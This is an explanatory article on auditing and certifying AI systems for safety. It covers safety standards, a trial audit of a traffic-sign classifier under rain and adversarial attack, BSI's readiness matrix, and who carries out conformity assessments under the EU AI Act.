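ISO/IEC TR 5469 was still in development when the 2021 paper appeared and was published in 2024. It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system's mistakes, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It also classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards are sufficient, sufficient with additional measures, or unsuitable. These distinctions help engineers decide where to use a network, but as a technical report, the document contains no binding requirements.

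ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, is specific to road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, with a safety life cycle that includes the training data and a structured argument that the component is safe enough. The manufacturer still has to justify what error rate is acceptable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that authorities and testing organisations use such standards as a reference when they evaluate safety concepts, so the standards can affect approval even though they are not law.

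### A safety argument and its counterclaim

The 2021 paper suggests using Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) where no standard fits. Adelard, where one of the paper's authors used to work, developed the method. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is relevant.

A developer might claim that a classifier overlooks fewer than one stop sign in a thousand in daylight. The evidence is that the classifier correctly read all 2,995 randomly chosen daylight photographs of stop signs in a test. The argument is that an error-free random sample of this size supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

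The assessor then makes the counterclaim that somebody could put a sticker on a sign. Random photographs of ordinary roads provide almost no evidence about that. The developer replies that the car also stops at every stop sign on its digital map, and adds test results for this fallback. But the map doesn't include temporary signs at roadworks. The developer must now test stickers on temporary signs, keep the system away from roadworks, or exclude deliberate attacks from the claim.

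Counterclaims reduce confirmation bias because assessors have to ask why a system might be unsafe instead of only collecting favourable evidence. The result still depends on which counterclaims they think of, and an assessor in 2010 would probably not have thought of the sticker.

### Six trade-offs and two strategies

Berghoff and colleagues described six trade-offs in 2021:

- More complex models may be harder to interpret and defend.
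- Broader tasks need more data and make verification harder.
- Stronger defences often reduce performance.
- Keeping a system's properties stable under drift requires frequent retraining and testing, which costs money.
- Auditors need access to the model and its development, while developers want to protect their intellectual property.
- External data and pre-trained networks save money but may contain backdoors.

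An auditor needs access to the network's internals to use verification, LRP and the strongest attacks, but not to use LIME or query attacks. The paper suggests that auditors without this access can sometimes attack a substitute model. If that attack fails, they learn even less than from a failed attack on the real network. Keeping a model secret offers limited protection against attackers, so the reasons for withholding it from auditors are mainly commercial. An inspection at the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement could address much of that concern.

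The paper recommends creating favourable conditions by narrowing the task, limiting the model's complexity, giving auditors access, or deciding against AI altogether. It also recommends advancing the technology through research on better metrics, more efficient adversarial training, realistic synthetic data, and combinations of different systems that check each other.

Narrowing the task is better where possible, as the aircraft networks with five inputs suggest. Otherwise, making a network easier to verify can make it much less accurate. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition were unusually small and trained to resist attacks. They classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly, on a dataset where good conventional networks exceed 95 per cent.

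The lane-keeping system described in the 2022 paper is evidence that making a system auditable does not always reduce its performance. Researchers from TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT modelled its control network on the nervous system of a threadworm, which has 302 neurons. The network has 19 neurons, each somewhat more complex than usual, with few connections between them. It is about a thousand times smaller than the control networks of comparable systems, yet it handled noisy images better. The researchers could identify the role of every neuron in a steering decision.

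But the explanation of individual neurons covers only the 19-neuron control network. Conventional convolutional networks first convert the camera image into the 32 values that this network receives. If a sticker on the road caused them to output the wrong values, an auditor could trace the steering decision through all 19 neurons without learning why the values were wrong. The researchers tested robustness to noise, which is much easier to withstand than an attack. Steering within a lane is also a narrower task than recognising every traffic sign.

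## From principles to tests: the readiness matrix, a trial audit and certification

The 2021 whitepaper set out a plan for developing standards in stages. Auditors would start with a few selected uses of AI and work out requirements and tests for them. They would collect the reusable parts in a modular toolbox, turn their experience into technical guidelines, and then take these to the standards bodies. Starting with particular uses makes sense because robustness requirements depend on the use. For example, a sign classifier has to cope with snow, and a face scanner with a new beard.

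In *Towards Secure AI Systems*, BSI's von Twickel (2023) described the process as iterative, with each new use case changing the general catalogue of requirements. The open tasks included shared infrastructure, such as test data, databases of driving scenarios and simulations. Without it, auditors of similar products can't compare their results.

### A matrix for tracking progress

Berghoff and colleagues proposed the Certification Readiness Matrix in 2022 to show how far auditing had progressed. Its rows cover the phases of an AI system's life cycle and how the system fits into an organisation, a use case and the physical world. Its seven columns are security, safety, performance, robustness, interpretability, traceability and risk management. Each cell receives a score from 0 (auditors can't check this aspect at all) to 10 (they can check it fully).

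For a traffic sign classifier, the cell for security in the data phase would show how well an auditor can tell whether someone has planted a backdoor in the photographs. A score of 10 would mean that good methods exist for checking this, not that any particular classifier had passed. The authors stressed that the matrix is a heuristic and not a certification scheme.

They filled in an example matrix from the ten workshop talks. Traceability, risk management and parts of performance scored highest, because auditors can largely adapt methods they already use for ordinary software. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability scored lowest, and the authors thought breakthroughs that would make them fully auditable were unlikely in the near future.

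The individual scores deserve little weight, as the authors acknowledged. They scored each talk's application by experience and intuition, and gave each cell the highest score that any talk had received. Suppose auditors can check a car's training data well but not its operation, and can check a medical app's operation well but not its training data. The combined matrix would show good scores in both phases, although nobody could audit either system from beginning to end. The highest of ten rough guesses is also likely to be too optimistic. Because adding a talk can never lower the maximum, a later matrix based on more talks could have higher scores even if no method had improved.

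Low scores are somewhat more informative, since none of the ten talks raised them. But the authors designed the matrix after the workshop, and the speakers had not tried to cover every cell, so a low score may partly reflect a gap in the programme. Readers can't tell how much, because the authors withheld the scores for individual talks to avoid misunderstandings. The overall pattern is still believable, because defences against attacks have often failed and tools can verify few networks.

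The authors planned to write scoring rules for every cell within a year. A rule might, for example, award 5 points only if a published test exists and two laboratories have obtained the same result with it. Two people could then score a cell independently and compare their answers. Von Twickel presented the matrix in June 2023, thirteen months after the whitepaper, citing the 2022 version and suggesting that several matrices be compared to cover different use cases and follow research over time. Von Twickel also announced a workshop by BSI, the TÜV association and HHI on the challenges of generative AI, to be held in Berlin on 10 November 2023.

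### What different uses demand

Several talks from the October 2021 workshop show why one list of tests would not suit every system. For cars, the demands depend on how much of the driving the system does. A common scale runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car drives itself in all conditions. One speaker explained that liability shifts from the driver to the manufacturer at level 3, and that validation effort then rises disproportionately up to level 5.

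Another speaker recommended combining cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, because even the best sensor eventually fails. This helps a car notice a pedestrian the camera has missed. It helps much less with traffic signs, since radar can't read the number on a speed limit sign.

A talk on cybersecurity described an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop marking painted on the road. The camera records both, but the recognition software misses the marking, so the planning software does not stop the car. An auditor who tests only the planning software would find nothing wrong with it, because it responds correctly to the information it receives.

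In biometrics, auditors measure the false acceptance rate, the share of impostors a system lets in. They measure it with ordinary impostors, so a system with a very low rate can still be open to attack by someone wearing a printed glasses frame designed to deceive the network. The speaker proposed adding tests for adversarial examples, reliance on irrelevant features such as the background, and attempts to copy the model.

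The United Nations focus group on health AI planned to test models on data that their developers never see. This would stop a developer from gradually fitting a network to the test, but somebody has to collect the data, keep them secret and replace them if they leak.

TÜV Austria had already applied an audit catalogue to a skin cancer app. The catalogue covered secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and privacy, and the audit revealed problems with private data and data bias. At that time TÜV Austria could use the catalogue to certify only low-risk applications, an odd category for a skin cancer app, since a missed melanoma can be fatal.

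### A trial audit of a traffic sign classifier

BSI tried out the first stages of the plan with the car parts maker ZF and TÜViT, a TÜV company that tests IT security. The aim, according to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), was generic requirements, test methods and tools for AI in cars. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues published the approach and a trial audit in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023).

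The team adapted existing safety and security standards into 50 requirements. ISO 26262, for instance, recommends comparing the model of a system with the finished code. A neural network has no code to compare in this way, so the team required an explanation of the network's decisions instead. Fairness and privacy were outside the project's scope.

To choose a system for the trial, the team compared ten driving functions by their relevance to safety, their complexity, how easily someone could attack them, the resources needed and how far the results would apply elsewhere. Lane keeping, road user detection and a traffic sign assistant made the shortlist. The team chose the sign assistant because it was the simplest of the three, although also the least relevant to safety. It shows signs to the driver but doesn't control the car.

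The team trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on 43 types of German traffic sign. The network classified more than 99 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The auditors tried three of the 50 requirements, one of them in two versions. For each requirement, they chose any necessary parameters, described the test and gave a verdict.

| Requirement | Test chosen | Result | Verdict |
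|---|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | More than 90% accuracy in simulated heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.7%) | Failed |
| The same | More than 90% accuracy under attack | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.4%) | Failed |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Inspection of code and documentation | Three separate datasets | Passed |
| Explanations of the model's decisions support a comparison with the intended design | Inspection of heat maps for 60 pictures of each sign type | The centre of the picture mattered most | Passed |

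The network's score in the rain fell short of the 90 per cent threshold by far more than the margin of error, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 2,580 randomly chosen pictures. The verdict depends much more on the threshold and rain conditions the auditors chose than on chance. The network would have passed with a threshold of 75 per cent, and it might also have passed at 90 per cent in lighter rain. Alagarswamy and colleagues said that both the threshold and the rain were examples, and that a real audit would need experts to justify them.

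Using overall accuracy was also a choice. The 2,580 pictures could be split evenly into 60 for each of the 43 sign types. If they were, a network could misread every picture of four types, including stop signs, and still pass with 90.7 per cent. A separate threshold for stop signs would prevent this, but 60 pictures are too few for a strong claim. Even if the network read all 60 correctly, the auditors could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it misreads fewer than about one stop sign in twenty.

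The team attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a picture in the direction that most increases the network's error, within a set limit. The paper gives the limit as 0.3 but doesn't say what this number measures, so another auditor could not repeat the test exactly from the paper alone. The attack changed digital pictures directly, although the team considered physical attacks, such as stickers, a larger threat and more important to test.

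The two passes are weaker evidence than the two failures. Splitting a collection into three sets ensures that no picture appears twice, but neighbouring frames from the same video can still end up in different sets, which the team warned against. An auditor would have to trace every picture back to its recording to rule this out.

The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, an explanation method. The team required the network to rely on the figure, colour or shape of the sign, and passed it because the maps highlighted the centre of the image. But other software crops the images around the sign before the network receives them, so the sign is nearly always in the centre. The maps are some evidence that the network doesn't rely on the background, but they don't show whether it used the number on the sign or only the red ring around it.

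The trial is weak evidence about the signs shown on real dashboards, because the team trained a standard network without a common preparation for bad weather, which is to add altered pictures to the training data. The trial does show that auditors can turn a vague requirement into a test that a network can fail, and that much of the work is justifying the numbers.

### Guidelines for cars and banks

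BSI planned a follow-up project with more complex systems, including some of industrial quality, and a technical guideline for approving vehicles. In January 2025 it submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. GRVA can write binding rules for cars in the many countries, including Germany, that approve them under United Nations vehicle regulations, but it doesn't have to adopt anything from the guidelines.

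In June 2025, BSI followed with its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, for banks and insurers throughout the EU. It offers criteria, suggests methods and tools for technical tests and document checks, and describes how to apply them. BSI intended it to help companies follow the EU's AI Act. By mid-2025, BSI had got as far in the plan as publishing guidance for two sectors.

### A catalogue meets an art installation

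A catalogue is useful only if an auditor can apply it to a system somebody else built. In *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried this with a catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a sister institute of HHI. They chose the software behind RIOT, an art installation that changes a film's plot according to the emotions it recognises in viewers' faces. The software was open source and seemed well documented.

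The catalogue works like a long questionnaire about documents and other evidence. The researchers concentrated on reliability and fairness. They concluded that the system's reliability could be certified with better testing and documentation, but that its fairness couldn't be certified without major further work, because nobody had specified the target groups or defined fair treatment. For the same reason, they didn't calculate any fairness metrics.

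They found the questionnaire thorough but slow, with some nearly redundant questions. They also suggested adding technical checks, since the catalogue relies entirely on documentation. Because it doesn't require anyone to examine the code, the catalogue is easier to use on proprietary systems, but a developer's description of a test is weaker evidence than a test the auditor has run.

The developers had stopped working on the software, so nobody could fill the gaps. A company seeking a certificate would probably answer the questions and fix some of the faults, so this case was a harsh test of the catalogue. The missing definition of fairness is a more general problem. The traffic sign auditors could invent a threshold of 90 per cent for a demonstration, but an auditor who invents the definition of fairness for a real product is checking the system against their own requirement.

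### Who assesses a high-risk system

The AI Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, including those for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as choosing job applicants, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

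A speaker at the 2021 workshop warned that developers might slightly alter an application to keep it off the list. The speaker presented an alternative that grades a system by how much damage it can do and how much people depend on its decisions.

A 2026 amendment to the act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gives considerable weight to how the provider describes a product. Under the amendment, an AI system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that solely assist the user don't count. An assistant that only displays traffic signs might therefore fall outside the definition, even though a driver may rely on it.

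Article 43 of the act determines who carries out the conformity assessment. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has authorised for this work, and TÜV companies already act as notified bodies for other products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purposes other than biometrics, such as recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
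| Biometrics, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the act. A notified body examines both too, can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and can demand access to the trained model as a last resort. These powers partly resolve the conflict over trade secrets that the 2021 whitepaper described, but only for the minority of systems that a notified body examines.

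A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. For a model that keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. An auditor then has to judge the limits of the learning process as well as the current model.

The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle approval law, and the EU can later add similar requirements to that law. A traffic sign classifier in a car is therefore not assessed under Article 43, and BSI's submission to the United Nations working party is more relevant to it than most of the act.

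### Later dates and the first standard

In 2022 Berghoff and colleagues expected the act to start applying within two to three years and wanted audit methods to be ready by then. The EU later set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing industry's federation, reports that an amendment postponed this to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lawmakers cited delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures as reasons for the change.

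A harmonised standard is a European standard that makes compliance easier to show. If a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the matching legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards, including robustness, accuracy, cybersecurity, datasets and quality management.

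The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). On 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards organisations draft AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

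EN 18286 deals with the provider's organisation and supports Article 17 of the act, on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it declares that the standard "changes everything". The October 2025 draft has sections on responsibilities, staff competence, testing, data management, changes to a system and the reporting of serious incidents. A provider that follows the standard must have a procedure for testing its product, but even a faultless procedure does not guarantee that the product performs well.

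The maker of the ResNet-18 classifier, for example, could record every training run and the 90 per cent threshold, test the network in simulated rain and document that it failed. An auditor of the management system would be satisfied if the company then followed its own rules for dealing with the failure, while an auditor of the product would want the network to read more signs correctly in the rain.

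The same caution applies to the ISO 42001 certificates that TÜV Rheinland and others sell. The European Commission points out that the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so a certificate doesn't bring the presumption of conformity.

A provider of emotion recognition software can assess its own system only if it has applied standards or EU specifications for requirements on the system itself, such as robustness and accuracy. EN 18286 is a standard for organisations rather than products and covers neither, so a company selling software like RIOT's could follow it completely and still need a notified body to carry out the assessment.
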